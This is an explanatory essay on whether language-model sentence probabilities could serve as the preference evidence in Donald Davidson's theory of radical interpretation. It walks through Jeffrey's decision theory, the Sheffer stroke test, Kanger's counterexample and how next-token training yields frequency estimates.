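# Does a language model's ranking of sentences show what it wants to be true, what it believes, or what is likely to be said?

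## Three ways to rank sentences, and which one a language model supplies

A language model is a computer program that calculates how likely each possible next piece of text is, given the text so far. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on language models. Multiplying together the probabilities of a sentence's pieces gives the probability of the whole sentence, so a language model can rank any list of sentences from most to least probable.

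The American philosopher Donald Davidson (1917–2003) used a different ranking, based on which of two sentences a person would rather have true. In *Problems of Rationality*, a posthumous collection of essays, Davidson (2004) argues that an interpreter could work out what the person believes, what she wants and what her words mean without already knowing her language. The interpreter would need enough of these preferences and some knowledge of what in the world causes them.

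A model's ranking looks similar. It also orders sentences before anyone has said what the sentences mean, and it covers any sentence we type in. Whether it is the kind of evidence Davidson used depends on what it ranks sentences by.

### The probability of a sentence

*On the attribution of confidence to large language models* (Keeling and Street, 2024) describes a language model as a function. The input is a sequence of tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. The output is a probability for every token in the model's vocabulary, and these probabilities add up to 1. Given "Who directed Fight Club?", a model might put most of its probability on "David". When the model is run again with "David" added to the input, "Fincher" may get the highest probability. To write text, a chatbot program picks a token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and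 runs the model again.

To score a sentence that already exists, one leaves out the lottery. One feeds the sentence in token by token and notes, at each step, the probability that the model gave to the token that actually comes next. The probability of the sentence is the product of these numbers. For a sentence *s* made of tokens *w*₁ to *w*ₙ, in a context *c*:

$$P(s \mid c) = P(w_1 \mid c) \times P(w_2 \mid c, w_1) \times \dots \times P(w_n \mid c, w_1, \dots, w_{n-1})$$

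The last token should be the full stop. Without it, the number for "It will rain" also takes in "It will rain frogs".

Products of this sort shrink quickly. Keeling and Street take fifty words with a probability of 0.8 each, which is generous, and the product is already down to about 0.000014. Longer texts give numbers so small that a computer rounds them to zero. Engineers therefore use logarithms, which turn the product into a sum:

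$$\log P(s \mid c) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log P(w_i \mid c, w_1, \dots, w_{i-1})$$

The natural logarithm of 0.8 is about −0.223, and fifty of those add up to about −11.16. A log-probability is never above zero, and the closer it is to zero, the more probable the sentence. Using log-probabilities instead of probabilities doesn't change the order of the sentences, because the logarithm rises whenever the probability rises.

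A sentence's probability depends on its context, the *c* in these formulas, so two sentences can swap ranks when the context changes. "The wolf was wearing a nightcap" is very improbable in a zoology textbook but fairly ordinary halfway through Little Red Riding Hood. Leaving the context empty doesn't remove this dependence, because the model then scores the sentence as the opening of a document, and openings differ from other text.

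The number estimates different things depending on how developers trained the model. In the first stage, the model predicts each next token in a very large body of text, and an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to reduce a penalty. The less probability the model gave to the actual next token, the larger the penalty. Developers repeat this until, as Keeling and Street put it, the model's estimates come close to the distribution of tokens in the training data. A model with only this training is a *base model*. Its sentence probability estimates how often text like *c* continues with *s*.

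Most chatbots are *post-trained models*. Developers make one by training a base model further, on examples of good answers or with rewards for answers that score well, until it responds as an assistant. Given the line "What is the capital of France?", a base model may well continue with "What is the capital of Spain?", since quiz questions tend to come in lists, while a post-trained model answers "Paris". One computes a sentence's probability the same way for both. But for a post-trained model, it is the probability that the system will produce the sentence after being trained towards the answers its developers wanted, rather than an estimate of how existing text continues.

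For either kind of model, it is easy to read too much into a high score. *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?* (Hu, Wilcox and colleagues, 2025) points out that a well-calibrated model *should* give "He went to the store" a higher probability than "Cordelia went to the store". People talk about some man or other far more often than about anyone called Cordelia, so the difference doesn't show that the model believes Cordelia stayed at home. A high score doesn't show that a sentence is grammatical either, since *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026) reports that log-probability doesn't reliably separate grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones.

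### What Davidson's interpreter has to go on

Davidson started from a thought experiment by his teacher, W. V. Quine, who imagined a linguist among people whose language she doesn't know at all. In the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version, in *Donald Davidson*, a rabbit runs past and a speaker calls out "Gavagai!". The linguist would say "Lo, a rabbit!" in his place, so she tentatively translates it that way. Quine's basic data were which sentences the speaker assents to or dissents from in which circumstances.

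Davidson called his own version *radical interpretation*. His interpreter wants to know the conditions under which each sentence is true, whereas Quine's linguist wanted a manual for matching foreign sentences with her own. Davidson replaced assent with a closely related attitude, *holding true*, which is taking a sentence to be true, whatever it means.

Whether a speaker holds a sentence true depends on both what it means and what he believes, and at the outset an interpreter knows neither. For example, he holds "Gavagai!" true because it means what it does and because he believes that there is a rabbit about. Knowing either the meaning or the belief would help the interpreter work out the other. Davidson's solution is the principle of *charity*. The interpreter assumes that the speaker is largely consistent by her own standards of logic, and that he largely believes what she would believe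 in his position, especially about things in plain view. With his beliefs roughly fixed, she can begin to work out what his sentences mean.

Davidson thinks that where an interpreter can't find a reasonable amount of consistency, there is nothing to interpret, so charity in this sense has little to do with kindness. It also allows for mistakes. If what she knows about the speaker makes an error the more sensible interpretation, for example because he had the sun in his eyes, she concludes that he made one.

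Davidson starts from the thin attitude of holding a sentence true, rather than from what the speaker intends by his words, because he argues that we generally find out exactly what someone intends, wants or believes by understanding what he says. A theory that explained meanings by detailed intentions would therefore assume facts as hard to establish as the meanings themselves. Belief, desire and meaning are interdependent, so the evidence has to lie outside all three, or at least be equally distant from each. Gross (2012), in *Davidson, first-person authority, and the evidence for semantics*, describes the requirement as evidence "sufficiently distant from the concepts to be illuminated".

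Davidson wanted a single attitude that one can detect without first knowing its content, and holding a sentence true more or less meets that requirement. Someone who watches a witness sign a statement in Finnish, under oath, can be fairly confident that the witness holds its sentences true without understanding a word of them. Holding true is still a mental attitude, and Davidson never claimed to have reduced the mind to behaviour.

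He later thought that knowing which sentences a speaker holds true was not enough to interpret them. An interpreter also needs to know how strongly the speaker believes things, since the meaning of a more theoretical sentence depends on what the speaker counts as evidence for it, and a yes or no doesn't show this. Holding a sentence true also has no direct connection with action, so to judge that the witness is sincere, rather than joking or lying to protect her brother, an interpreter already has to assume quite a lot about what she wants.

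Decision theory, the mathematical study of choice under uncertainty, seemed to offer what was missing. Davidson had worked in the field himself, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson* counts a 1957 book on experiments in decision making among his early work. Frank Ramsey had shown in the 1920s how to work out both a person's degrees of belief and the values she puts on outcomes from her choices among gambles alone. But the experimenter has to describe the gambles to her in words, and he simply assumes that she understands the words as he does.

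Davidson proposed dropping that assumption. The basic evidence becomes *preferring true*, which means wanting one sentence to be true rather than another. The interpreter records this preference before knowing what either sentence means. Similarly, someone looking at a marked ballot in a foreign language can see which of two propositions the voter wants to come true without knowing what either one proposes. The method for getting from many such preferences to beliefs and meanings is technical, and relies on an axiom of Richard Jeffrey's decision theory and a test for identifying the connective "not both".

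Sentence probabilities easily meet one requirement, that the evidence be available before the researcher understands the sentences. A researcher with access to a model's output probabilities can rank ten thousand Finnish sentences in an afternoon without knowing any Finnish. But it doesn't follow that the ranking records an attitude to whether the sentences are true.

### Said, believed, wanted

We can rank two sentences, *s* and *t*, in three ways for a speaker in a particular situation. She may be more likely to say *s* than *t*. She may believe *s* more strongly, meaning that she has a higher credence, or degree of belief from 0 to 1, in *s*. Or she may want *s* to be true more than *t*. Jeffrey calls this higher desirability, which means that she expects things to be better if *s* is true than if *t* is.

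Suppose Ines and her brother are waiting for their flight home while the fog outside gets thicker. She thinks "The airline will cancel our flight" is about 80 per cent likely to be true, and she dreads it. She would love "The airline will move us to first class" to be true, but gives it perhaps a 2 per cent chance. She is certain that "The plane is heavier than my suitcase" is true, but it is too obvious to mention.

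| | How likely she is to say it | How strongly she believes it | How much she wants it true |
|---|---|---|---|
| The airline will cancel our flight. | 1st | 2nd | 3rd |
| The airline will move us to first class. | 2nd | 3rd | 1st |
| The plane is heavier than my suitcase. | 3rd | 1st | 2nd |

She grumbles about the cancellation, may joke about first class, and will never mention the relative weight of the plane. The sentence about the plane's weight comes second in the last column because she is already sure of it, so its truth leaves her prospects unchanged. Those prospects are better than a cancellation and worse than an upgrade.

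Each sentence comes first in one column, second in another and last in the third, so no two columns give the same order. But two of the three columns must agree on any pair, because there are only two ways to rank two sentences. Between the cancellation and first class, Ines is more likely to say the one she believes more strongly. Between first class and the suitcase, she is more likely to say the one she wants more. A researcher who tested only pairs like the first could become convinced that the chance of saying a sentence measures belief, while a colleague who tested only pairs like the second could use the same column and become convinced that it measures desire.

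A description of a mind also needs separate entries for belief and desire. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Chalmers imagines a log of everything an AI system thinks. His small chess example has one line for the goal of winning and another for a credence of 0.8 that a certain queen move will win. A ranking by log-probability gives only one number per sentence. Davidson also began with a single ordering and hoped to extract measures of both belief and desire from it, but he used an ordering by preference, which belief and desire jointly produce.

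A base model's log-probability ranking most obviously expresses the relation in the first column, because developers trained the model to estimate what comes next in a text. If the text so far is a story about Ines in the fog, the model estimates how likely the story is to have her say each sentence. That may not be the whole answer, because predicting what people write requires some grasp of how things are. Keeling and Street note that general knowledge can take the form of a next-token problem, as in "Paris is the capital of", where the likelier continuation is also the true one.

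Some researchers treat a model's output probabilities as its credences. In one technique that Keeling and Street describe, the researcher enters "Fincher directed Fight Club. True or False?" and, if the model gives "True" a probability of 75 per cent, reports a credence of 0.75. This is the probability of the word "True" as an answer to the question, which is different from the probability of the sentence about Fincher. Keeling and Street find it plausible that language models have credences, though they call the evidence inconclusive, and they doubt that current techniques measure those credences reliably.

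As for the third column, Davidson did not say how an interpreter should find out which of two sentences someone prefers true. He thought the interpreter could guess, because with the wrong procedure "the theory will yield nothing intelligible". One could try log-probability as the procedure by counting the more probable of two sentences as the one preferred true, then applying his theory to the results and checking whether it yields recognisable beliefs and desires.

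## How Davidson gets belief, desire and meaning from preferences among sentences

Davidson set out the theory in "A Unified Theory of Thought, Meaning, and Action", first published in 1980. When Ines prefers one sentence to be true rather than another, her preference depends on what she takes the sentences to mean, what she thinks would probably happen if they were true, and how much she would like that. The theory starts from the problem that an interpreter who sees only the preference has to work out all three together.

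### Why bets will not do

Ramsey had faced a smaller version of this problem. If someone picks one bet over another, she may think its prize is more likely or want it more. He started by looking for an event that she considers as likely as not. Suppose she would rather have a horse than a hat. One bet gives her the horse if a coin lands heads and the hat if it lands tails, and another bet reverses the prizes. If she doesn't mind which bet she gets, and doesn't care how the coin lands apart from the prizes, she must think heads and tails equally likely.

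Rabinowicz and Österberg (1980), in *Donald Davidson i Uppsala*, a Swedish report on a series of lectures by Davidson, explain how the experimenter can use an even chance to measure her preferences and beliefs. The experimenter offers her a choice between a bicycle for certain and an even chance of the horse or the hat. If she takes the chance, she prefers the horse to the bicycle by more than she prefers the bicycle to the hat. By varying the odds, the experimenter can put numbers on these gaps. To find out how likely she thinks rain is, the experimenter has her choose between a bet that gives her the horse if it rains and the hat if it doesn't, and a bet on the same prizes at known odds. The known odds at which she is indifferent between the two bets equal her credence in rain.

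All of this requires the experimenter to tell her what the bets are. A bet connects an event with a prize, and Davidson points out that an interpreter can't tell that a sentence describes such a connection without having already interpreted much of the language. Ramsey's method also needs events that the person doesn't care about in themselves. An experimenter can pick a coin toss, but an interpreter has to work with whatever sentences the speaker has.

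Even when both sides speak the same language, the wording of a choice can affect what people choose. Flaten (2020), in *Toward a formal representation of radical interpretation*, illustrates this with an experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman. They asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600. The first would save 200 people. The second had a one-third chance of saving everyone and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Of 152 people, 72 per cent chose the first. But when the experimenters described the same programmes by the number of deaths, with 400 people dying under the first, a majority chose the second. An experimenter who recorded only the outcomes on offer, and not the wording, would have recorded contradictory preferences.

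In Jeffrey's decision theory, which doesn't need bets, a person ranks propositions by how much she wants them to be true. Each proposition has a credence and a desirability. His calculations use no information about the propositions except how "and", "or" and "not" combine them. Davidson could therefore replace the propositions with uninterpreted sentences, provided the interpreter can find out which of the speaker's expressions mean "and", "or" and "not".

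### The desirability axiom

Write prob(*s*) for the speaker's credence in a sentence *s*, and des(*s*) for its desirability. Davidson takes over Jeffrey's central axiom and applies it to sentences. If the speaker gives *s* and *t* no chance of both being true, and some chance of at least one being true, then

$$\text{des}(s \text{ or } t) = \frac{\text{prob}(s)\,\text{des}(s) + \text{prob}(t)\,\text{des}(t)}{\text{prob}(s) + \text{prob}(t)}$$

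The desirability of "*s* or *t*" is the average of the desirabilities of *s* and *t*, weighted by how probable each sentence is. If Ines would be glad to fly on Monday and sorry to fly on Tuesday, then the desirability of "We will fly on Monday or Tuesday" falls between the two, closer to that of the day she thinks more likely.

The axiom takes the place of Ramsey's bets. Davidson's example is the sentence "The agent bets one dollar", where the agent thinks she will win five dollars if the next card is a club. Suppose that betting is worth 4 to her if the card is a club and −1 if it isn't, and that she thinks the chance of a club is one in four. The desirability of the sentence is then ¼ × 4 + ¾ × (−1) = 0.25. Making the sentence true means taking a risk, so the example has the structure of a bet even though no experimenter has offered one. It also doesn't matter if the agent likes clubs,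 because the desirability of betting and drawing a club already includes that.

A sentence and its negation can't both be true, and one of them must be, so we can put ¬*s* ("not *s*") in place of *t*. Then "*s* or *t*" becomes "*s* or not *s*", which is a tautology, a sentence that is true whatever happens. Call it *T*. The two probabilities add up to 1, so the denominator disappears:

$$\text{des}(T) = \text{prob}(s)\,\text{des}(s) + (1 - \text{prob}(s))\,\text{des}(\neg s)$$

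Subtracting des(¬*s*) from both sides gives

$$\text{des}(T) - \text{des}(\neg s) = \text{prob}(s)\,[\text{des}(s) - \text{des}(\neg s)]$$

and dividing by the bracket gives a credence made entirely of desirabilities:

$$\text{prob}(s) = \frac{\text{des}(T) - \text{des}(\neg s)}{\text{des}(s) - \text{des}(\neg s)}$$

A tautology *T*, such as "It will rain or it will not rain", gives the speaker no new information, so des(*T*) measures how desirable her current prospects are. Jeffrey sets it at 0. If des(*s*) is 2 and des(¬*s*) is −1, then prob(*s*) = (0 + 1) / (2 + 1) = 1/3.

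Ines's case shows why we can work out what someone believes from what she wants. She thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that the airline will cancel her flight. Because she already mostly expects this, confirmation would lower her prospects only slightly, say from 0 to −1, while news that the plane will leave would raise them to 4. The formula gives (0 − 4) / (−1 − 4) = 0.8. If she had been confident of flying, news of a cancellation would have changed her prospects more than news that the plane would leave.

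When the speaker doesn't care whether *s* is true, des(*s*) and des(¬*s*) are equal and the formula becomes zero divided by zero. The interpreter then has to combine *s* with something the speaker does care about. Ines may not care how a coin lands, but she will care about "Either the coin lands heads and we fly, or it lands tails and we don't".

The interpreter starts with only the speaker's ranking of sentences and has to work out numbers like 2 and −1 from it. Davidson's method begins with pairs of sentences that rank equally, both above *T*. If their negations also rank equally, the speaker must give the two sentences the same credence. If one negation ranks lower than the other, the speaker must give the sentence it negates the higher credence, because losing something good is worse the more one expected it. Once the interpreter has two incompatible sentences with equal credence, the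 axiom puts "*s* or *t*" exactly halfway between them in desirability. The interpreter can keep halving the intervals by finding more such pairs, provided the speaker has suitable sentences at each step.

### Finding "not both"

The calculation so far has used "or" and "not", which the interpreter can't yet recognise. To find them, Davidson uses a consequence of the axiom that involves only the order. Since des(*T*) is a weighted average of des(*s*) and des(¬*s*), *s* and ¬*s* can't both rank above *T* or both rank below it. Ines can be pleased to hear that the plane will leave, or pleased to hear that it won't, but not both.

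Checking this still requires a way to recognise negations and tautologies. Davidson gets both from one connective, the *Sheffer stroke*, where *s* | *t* means "not both *s* and *t*". For any sentence *s*, the negation is *s* | *s*, because "not both *s* and *s*" means the same as "not *s*". The sentence *s* | (*s* | *s*) then means "not both *s* and not *s*", which is a tautology.

Suppose, then, that the interpreter has noticed an expression that joins two sentences into a longer one. Write it as ∘. Davidson's test, with the tautology in a slightly simpler form than his, has two conditions:

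- For all sentences *s* and *x*, if *s* ranks above *x* ∘ (*x* ∘ *x*), then *s* ∘ *s* does not rank above it. If *s* ranks below *x* ∘ (*x* ∘ *x*), then *s* ∘ *s* does not rank below it.
- For at least one pair of sentences *s* and *t*, *s* ∘ *s* and *t* ∘ *t* rank differently.

"And" fails the first condition because "*s* and *s*" is equivalent to *s*, and "*x* and *x* and *x*" is equivalent to *x*. The condition would therefore require that whenever *s* ranks above *x*, *s* does not rank above *x*. "Or" fails for the same reason. The second condition rules out connectives for which *s* ∘ *s* is always a tautology, such as "if ... then". A connective is truth-functional when the truth of the whole depends only on the truth of the parts. Davidson claims that the only truth-functional connective left is the Sheffer stroke.

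The interpreter can carry out this test without understanding any of the sentences, and so can a researcher with a list of log-probabilities. But a ranking by log-probability can easily fail the test, because people rarely write tautologies and both *s* and ¬*s* may be more likely than a tautology.

### From "not both" to the coffee

Logicians can define every other truth-functional connective from the Sheffer stroke. If ~*s* always has the same rank as *s* | *s*, the tilde means "not". "*s* and *t*" is equivalent to (*s* | *t*) | (*s* | *t*), and "*s* or *t*" to (*s* | *s*) | (*t* | *t*), so the interpreter looks for expressions that form compounds with the same ranks as these. She has to assume that the speaker ranks logically equivalent sentences equally. Jeffrey didn't need this extra assumption, because logically equivalent sentences express the same proposition in his theory.

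She can now calculate a credence and a desirability for every sentence, but she still doesn't know what any of the simple ones mean. For example, she might know that Ines is 80 per cent sure of a sentence and dreads it being true, without knowing that it is about a flight.

The next step uses patterns in what the speaker believes, which Davidson expects to reveal the words for "all" and "some" and how sentences divide into names and predicates. The sign for identity should be fairly easy to find, because someone who holds "*a* = *b*" and "*Fa*" true will generally hold "*Fb*" true too, whatever the predicate *F* means. For instance, someone who thinks that Mark Twain is Samuel Clemens and that Mark Twain wrote novels will also think that Samuel Clemens wrote novels.

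The interpreter now has to observe what is happening around the speaker as well as his preferences. If his credence in "The coffee is ready" regularly rises when the coffee is ready and falls when it isn't, she can tentatively conclude that the sentence, as he uses it, is true if and only if the coffee is ready. Words like "this" and "now", and verb tenses, are especially useful because they tie what he says to particular things and moments. She also relies on charity here, by assuming that he usually notices whether the coffee is ready.

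The interpreter wants a whole theory of truth conditions. Davidson borrowed its form from the logician Alfred Tarski, who had shown for artificial languages how a limited number of rules about words and constructions can settle the truth conditions of endlessly many sentences. Flaten explains that Tarski took translation for granted and used it to define truth, whereas Davidson took truth for granted and used it to arrive at interpretation. To get the meaning of "The coffee is ready", the interpreter needs the truth conditions of other sentences as well, because the same words appear in many sentences and one set of rules has to fit them all.

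The meanings of words for things nobody can see directly depend more on how the speaker reasons. Suppose the interpreter has guessed that one sentence means there is a patter on the roof and another means it is raining. If she is right, the speaker should usually be more confident of the second when he is more confident of the first. She needs to know his degrees of belief to trace such connections.

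Davidson called his procedure a "conceptual exercise", meant to show how belief, desire and meaning depend on one another. He did not think anyone learns a language this way.

### How far the preferences fix the numbers

The mathematician Ethan Bolker proved the theorem behind Jeffrey's method. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (London and Mohseni, 2025) lists the theorem's four conditions on a person's preferences: ordering, averaging, impartiality and continuity. If preferences over a rich enough set of propositions meet these conditions, there are credences and desirabilities that reproduce the preferences.

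Ordering means that the person can compare any two propositions and her comparisons form a consistent ranking. Averaging means that when *A* and *B* are incompatible, "*A* or *B*" ranks between them, or level with both if they rank equally. Continuity rules out sudden jumps in the ranking along an endless series of ever stronger or ever weaker propositions.

Impartiality is a way of checking whether two equally desirable propositions have equal credence. The test joins each by "or" to a third proposition, which is incompatible with both and ranks differently from them. If the two combined propositions rank equally, the original two must carry equal weight in the average. Impartiality requires that the combinations also rank equally with any other such third proposition.

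The theorem doesn't give a unique answer. Starting from one set of credences and desirabilities, one can produce others that fit exactly the same preferences. Rabinowicz, in *Preference Logic and Radical Interpretation*, gives the formulas. For suitable numbers *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*,

$$\text{des}'(s) = \frac{a\,\text{des}(s) + b}{c\,\text{des}(s) + d} \qquad \text{prob}'(s) = \text{prob}(s) \times (c\,\text{des}(s) + d)$$

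The numbers are suitable if *ad* − *bc* is positive, and if *c* des(*s*) + *d* is positive for every sentence *s* and equals 1 when *s* is a tautology.

In the earlier example, *s* had a desirability of 2, ¬*s* had −1, and the credence in *s* was 1/3. Let *a* = 9, *b* = 0, *c* = 0.4 and *d* = 1, and suppose that no sentence has a desirability of −2.5 or less. The desirability of *s* is now 18 / 1.8 = 10, and that of ¬*s* is −9 / 0.6 = −15. The credence in *s* is 1/3 × 1.8 = 0.6. These numbers also satisfy the axiom, since 0.6 × 10 and 0.4 × 15 are both 6, and they leave every sentence in the same place in the ranking. But under the new numbers the speaker thinks *s* more likely than not, rather than less.

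Davidson welcomed this latitude because he expected the same in interpreting words, where we can often change what we take a speaker to mean if we also change what we take him to believe. He compared the indeterminacy of interpretation to the choice between measuring weight in grams and in ounces. That comparison understates the indeterminacy of credences, which can change which of two sentences counts as more probable, whereas switching from grams to ounces never changes which of two parcels is heavier. The credences are fixed only if the speaker's desirabilities have no upper or lower limit, because *c* must then be 0.

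### Kanger's counterexample

Davidson tried at least one other connective before the Sheffer stroke. Rabinowicz has reconstructed the earlier attempts, and Davidson confirmed some of the details to him.

In a 1978 lecture in Kirchberg, Austria, Davidson proposed starting with "neither ... nor", from which one can also define all the other logical connectives. "Neither *s* nor *s*" means "not *s*". His test was that a person should rank *s* above *t* exactly when they rank "neither *t* nor *t*" above "neither *s* nor *s*". This relies on the principle that someone who prefers *s* to *t* must also prefer "not *t*" to "not *s*".

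The principle is false in Jeffrey's theory. Suppose a woman is 90 per cent sure that she will keep her job and gives herself a 10 per cent chance of winning a weekend away in a raffle. Keeping the job has a desirability of 1 and losing it −9. Winning the raffle has a desirability of 2 and not winning it about −0.22. She ranks winning the raffle above keeping her job, because she expects to keep the job anyway, but she doesn't rank losing her job above not winning the raffle.

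According to Rabinowicz, the principle holds only when the two sentences are probabilistically independent, meaning that learning whether one is true would not change the speaker's credence in the other. Davidson saw that he needed a way to detect independence from preferences, and thought someone could probably devise one. The philosopher Isaac Levi later proved that this is impossible, because if two sentences are independent on one set of credences that fits the preferences, they are dependent on infinitely many others that fit equally well. Levi suggested that the interpreter might narrow these down using her own beliefs and values, as charity allows. Rabinowicz is doubtful, because charity comes in only later, when the interpreter begins to assign meanings, although he grants that she might then revise her earlier guesses.

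Even if the job and the raffle are independent, the principle fails for them, because it requires the two sentences to be equally probable. Rabinowicz also notes that the Sheffer stroke would pass the same test, since "not both *s* and *s*" means "not *s*" too, so the interpreter couldn't tell the two connectives apart.

Davidson's next candidate, in a 1979 lecture in Oslo, was exclusive disjunction, "one or the other but not both". He proposed that if *s* ranks above *t*, then "*s* or *t* but not both" should rank between them, or level with one of them. His host, the philosopher Dagfinn Føllesdal, had brought in the Swedish logician Stig Kanger to help with the formal side, and Kanger showed Davidson that the test doesn't work.

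Rabinowicz gives a counterexample that works for any three equally likely outcomes with desirabilities of 0, 2 and 3. Suppose these are winning nothing, a book and a lamp, respectively. "You win nothing or the book" has a desirability of 1, and "You win nothing or the lamp" has a desirability of 1.5. Both sentences are true if you win nothing, so if exactly one is true, you have won the book or the lamp. That has a desirability of 2.5, which is higher than that of either sentence. The desirability of exactly one sentence being true is sure to fall between the desirabilities of the two sentences only when they can't both be true.

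In 1980 Kanger published a two-page note that turned the failed test into a paradox, without mentioning Davidson. Suppose the test were sound, and write *X* for "*A* or *B* but not both". If *A* ranks above *B*, then *X* ranks between them. If *X* isn't level with *A*, the test also applies to *A* and *X*. "*A* or *X* but not both" is equivalent to *B*, so *B* must rank between *A* and *X*, which is possible only if *B* and *X* are level. So *X* is level with *A* or with *B*. By the same argument, *X* is level with ¬*A* or with ¬*B*, because "¬*A* or ¬*B* but not both" is equivalent to *X*. It follows that two sentences and their negations could never occupy four different ranks. But the two sentences about the prizes rank at 1 and 1.5, and their negations at 3 and 2.

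Kanger also helped to refine the Sheffer stroke version, and Davidson thanks him in a footnote. It isn't clear when Davidson arrived at this version. Rabinowicz writes that Davidson presented it in his Uppsala lectures in the spring of 1980, with Kanger as host, but Rabinowicz and Österberg wrote in a report published that year that Davidson had not yet found a way to identify the connectives. The essay has the Sheffer stroke test in *Problems of Rationality*, but according to Rabinowicz the 1980 printing still had "neither ... nor".

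### What the test still lets through

Rabinowicz found that connectives other than the Sheffer stroke also meet the two conditions of the final test. If ∘ means "neither ... nor", then *x* ∘ (*x* ∘ *x*) means "neither *x* nor not *x*", a contradiction. In Jeffrey's theory a contradiction has no desirability, because nobody can choose to make one true. Nothing ranks above or below it, so the first condition never applies, and "neither ... nor" passes. A connective that always produces a falsehood also passes.

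Rabinowicz easily closes this gap by adding the condition that, for some *s* and *x*, *s* ranks at least as high as *x* ∘ (*x* ∘ *x*). The compound then can't be a contradiction, because contradictions have no place in the ranking. With this addition, the Sheffer stroke is the only truth-functional connective that passes.

But the interpreter doesn't know that the expression she has found is truth-functional. It might mean "it is impossible that both" or "it is improbable that both", and Rabinowicz thinks that expressions like these can pass the same test. She could rule them out if she also knew which sentences the speaker holds true and which he holds false. A speaker should hold a Sheffer stroke compound false exactly when he holds both parts true. "Improbable" doesn't follow this rule, since someone can deny that it is improbable that both trains will be late without believing that both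 will be.

Davidson had relied for years on the attitude of holding a sentence true, so it is a little surprising that he didn't use it here. Rabinowicz suggests that he may have found it more elegant to rely on one kind of evidence, or that he had come to doubt whether holding true, which is all-or-nothing, fits well with degrees of belief. For example, the owner of one ticket in a large lottery can be almost certain that it will lose, and equally certain about each of the other tickets, without believing that they will all lose.

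The procedure is also circular. The test assumes that the speaker ranks sentences by expected desirability, as Jeffrey's theory requires. The interpreter can check this only by seeing whether the speaker's preferences satisfy conditions such as averaging, and she can't state those conditions until she has used the test to identify "or" and "not".

Real people may not satisfy them. Rabinowicz describes someone who prefers a million dollars to a 90 per cent chance of five million. A mixture that gave him an equal chance of each option would leave him with a 50 per cent chance of one million, a 45 per cent chance of five million and a 5 per cent chance of nothing. Since the mixture already carries some risk of getting nothing, he may feel that he might as well go for the larger prize, and prefer the 90 per cent chance of five million to the mixture. The mixture then ranks below both options,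 which averaging forbids.

Rabinowicz deals with both the circle and the non-truth-functional connectives by having the interpreter test a hypothesis. She assumes that ∘ is the Sheffer stroke. If the speaker's preferences then satisfy Jeffrey's conditions, she has good reason to think that she was right about the connective and about how he ranks sentences. If they don't, she tries another expression, and if none works, she looks for another kind of evidence.

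This answer has some force, because a wrong assumption can produce results so strange that the interpreter would suspect it. Suppose a pessimist ranks each sentence by the worst way in which it could be true. A tautology, *T*, is compatible with the worst possibility, so nothing ranks below it. If *s* ranks above *T*, then *s* excludes the worst possibility, so ¬*s* must allow it and rank level with *T*. The pessimist's preferences therefore pass the test for the Sheffer stroke. But when the interpreter puts them into the formula for credence, des(*T*) − des(¬*s*) is zero, so prob(*s*) is zero as well. The pessimist then seems to be certain that everything he would welcome is false, however likely it is.

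The objection Rabinowicz considers most serious is about the size of the language. Bolker's theorem applies only if the set of propositions is *atomless* and *complete*. A set is atomless if for every consistent proposition in it there is a stronger one that is also consistent. It is complete, roughly, if for any collection of its propositions, even an infinite one, it contains a proposition exactly as strong as all of them put together.

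No language meets both requirements. A language that can express only finitely many different things has strongest consistent sentences, so it isn't atomless. Now suppose a language has infinitely many simple sentences, and we count sentences as the same if they are equivalent by the logic of "and", "or" and "not". Any consistent sentence uses only finitely many of the simple ones, so we can always strengthen it by adding another, and the language is atomless.

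But suppose we choose either the sentence or its negation for every simple sentence. If the language were complete, it would contain one sentence exactly as strong as all these choices together. That sentence would settle every simple sentence, and no one could strengthen it without contradiction. An atomless language can't contain such a sentence. Rabinowicz includes a proof by the philosopher Sten Lindström that no countable set of propositions, meaning one whose members can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, can be both complete and atomless. The sentences of a language are always countable. Rabinowicz thinks Davidson had to replace propositions with sentences to avoid assuming what the sentences mean, and in doing so lost the theorem he needed.

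An interpreter might be able to settle for approximate measurements. Davidson already accepted that interpretation leaves some things undetermined, and a large language might determine credences and desirabilities closely enough. Rabinowicz thinks this could save the project, but someone would have to prove that the theorem holds approximately for such languages, which he doesn't expect to be easy. He finds it surprising that Davidson never dealt with the problem.

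According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory*, most decision theorists follow Jeffrey in thinking that a rational person's preferences needn't cover everything, as long as she could extend them coherently. Similarly, we can treat a speaker's ranking of sentences as part of a larger ranking of propositions that does satisfy Bolker's conditions. If such a ranking exists, the theorem supplies credences and desirabilities for it, and therefore for the sentences. But there may be many such rankings, and they may give the same sentence different credences.

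## What the probability of a sentence is made of

A base model's ranking of sentences depends on what people write, which is shaped by more than their beliefs and desires. People pick topics, leave out what everyone knows, prefer common words and make mistakes.

### Why prediction gives frequencies

During training, the penalty for each token is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave it. Suppose the words "The bridge is" come up 100 times in the training text, followed by "open" 70 times and by "closed" 30 times. If the model gives "open" a probability of *q* and "closed" the remaining 1 − *q*, the average penalty is

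$$-0.7 \log q - 0.3 \log (1 - q)$$

This is about 0.69 when *q* is 0.5 and about 0.76 when *q* is 0.9. It is lowest, at about 0.61, when *q* is 0.7, which is how often "open" follows. So training pushes the model's probabilities towards the frequencies in the text, whether or not any bridge is open.

Cotterell, Svete and colleagues explain in *Formal Aspects of Language Modeling* (2024) that, under strong assumptions, a model's probabilities converge on the distribution that produced the training text as the amount of text grows. One assumption is that some setting of the model's parameters reproduces that distribution exactly, which they doubt is true in practice. If no setting does, the goal of training is the closest match available.

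Most sentences never appear in the training text, so the model has to estimate their probability from similar text. It never gives a sentence a probability of exactly zero, because the penalty would be infinite if that sentence turned up, whereas giving gibberish a little probability barely increases the penalty.

A base model therefore ranks sentences by how likely one is to come across them. In *Testing the limits of natural language models for predicting human language judgments*, Golan, Siegelman and colleagues (2022) asked 100 native English speakers which of two sentences they were more likely to come across, and compared their answers with the rankings of nine models. The models mostly agreed on random pairs of sentences from Reddit. The researchers then searched for pairs on which two models disagreed sharply. GPT-2, which matched people's choices best overall, gave "Rust is generally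 caused by salt and sand" a log-probability of −50.72, and "Where is Vernon Roche when you need him" −32.26. GPT-2 thus rated the second sentence about 100 million times more probable, but all ten people who saw the pair chose the first.

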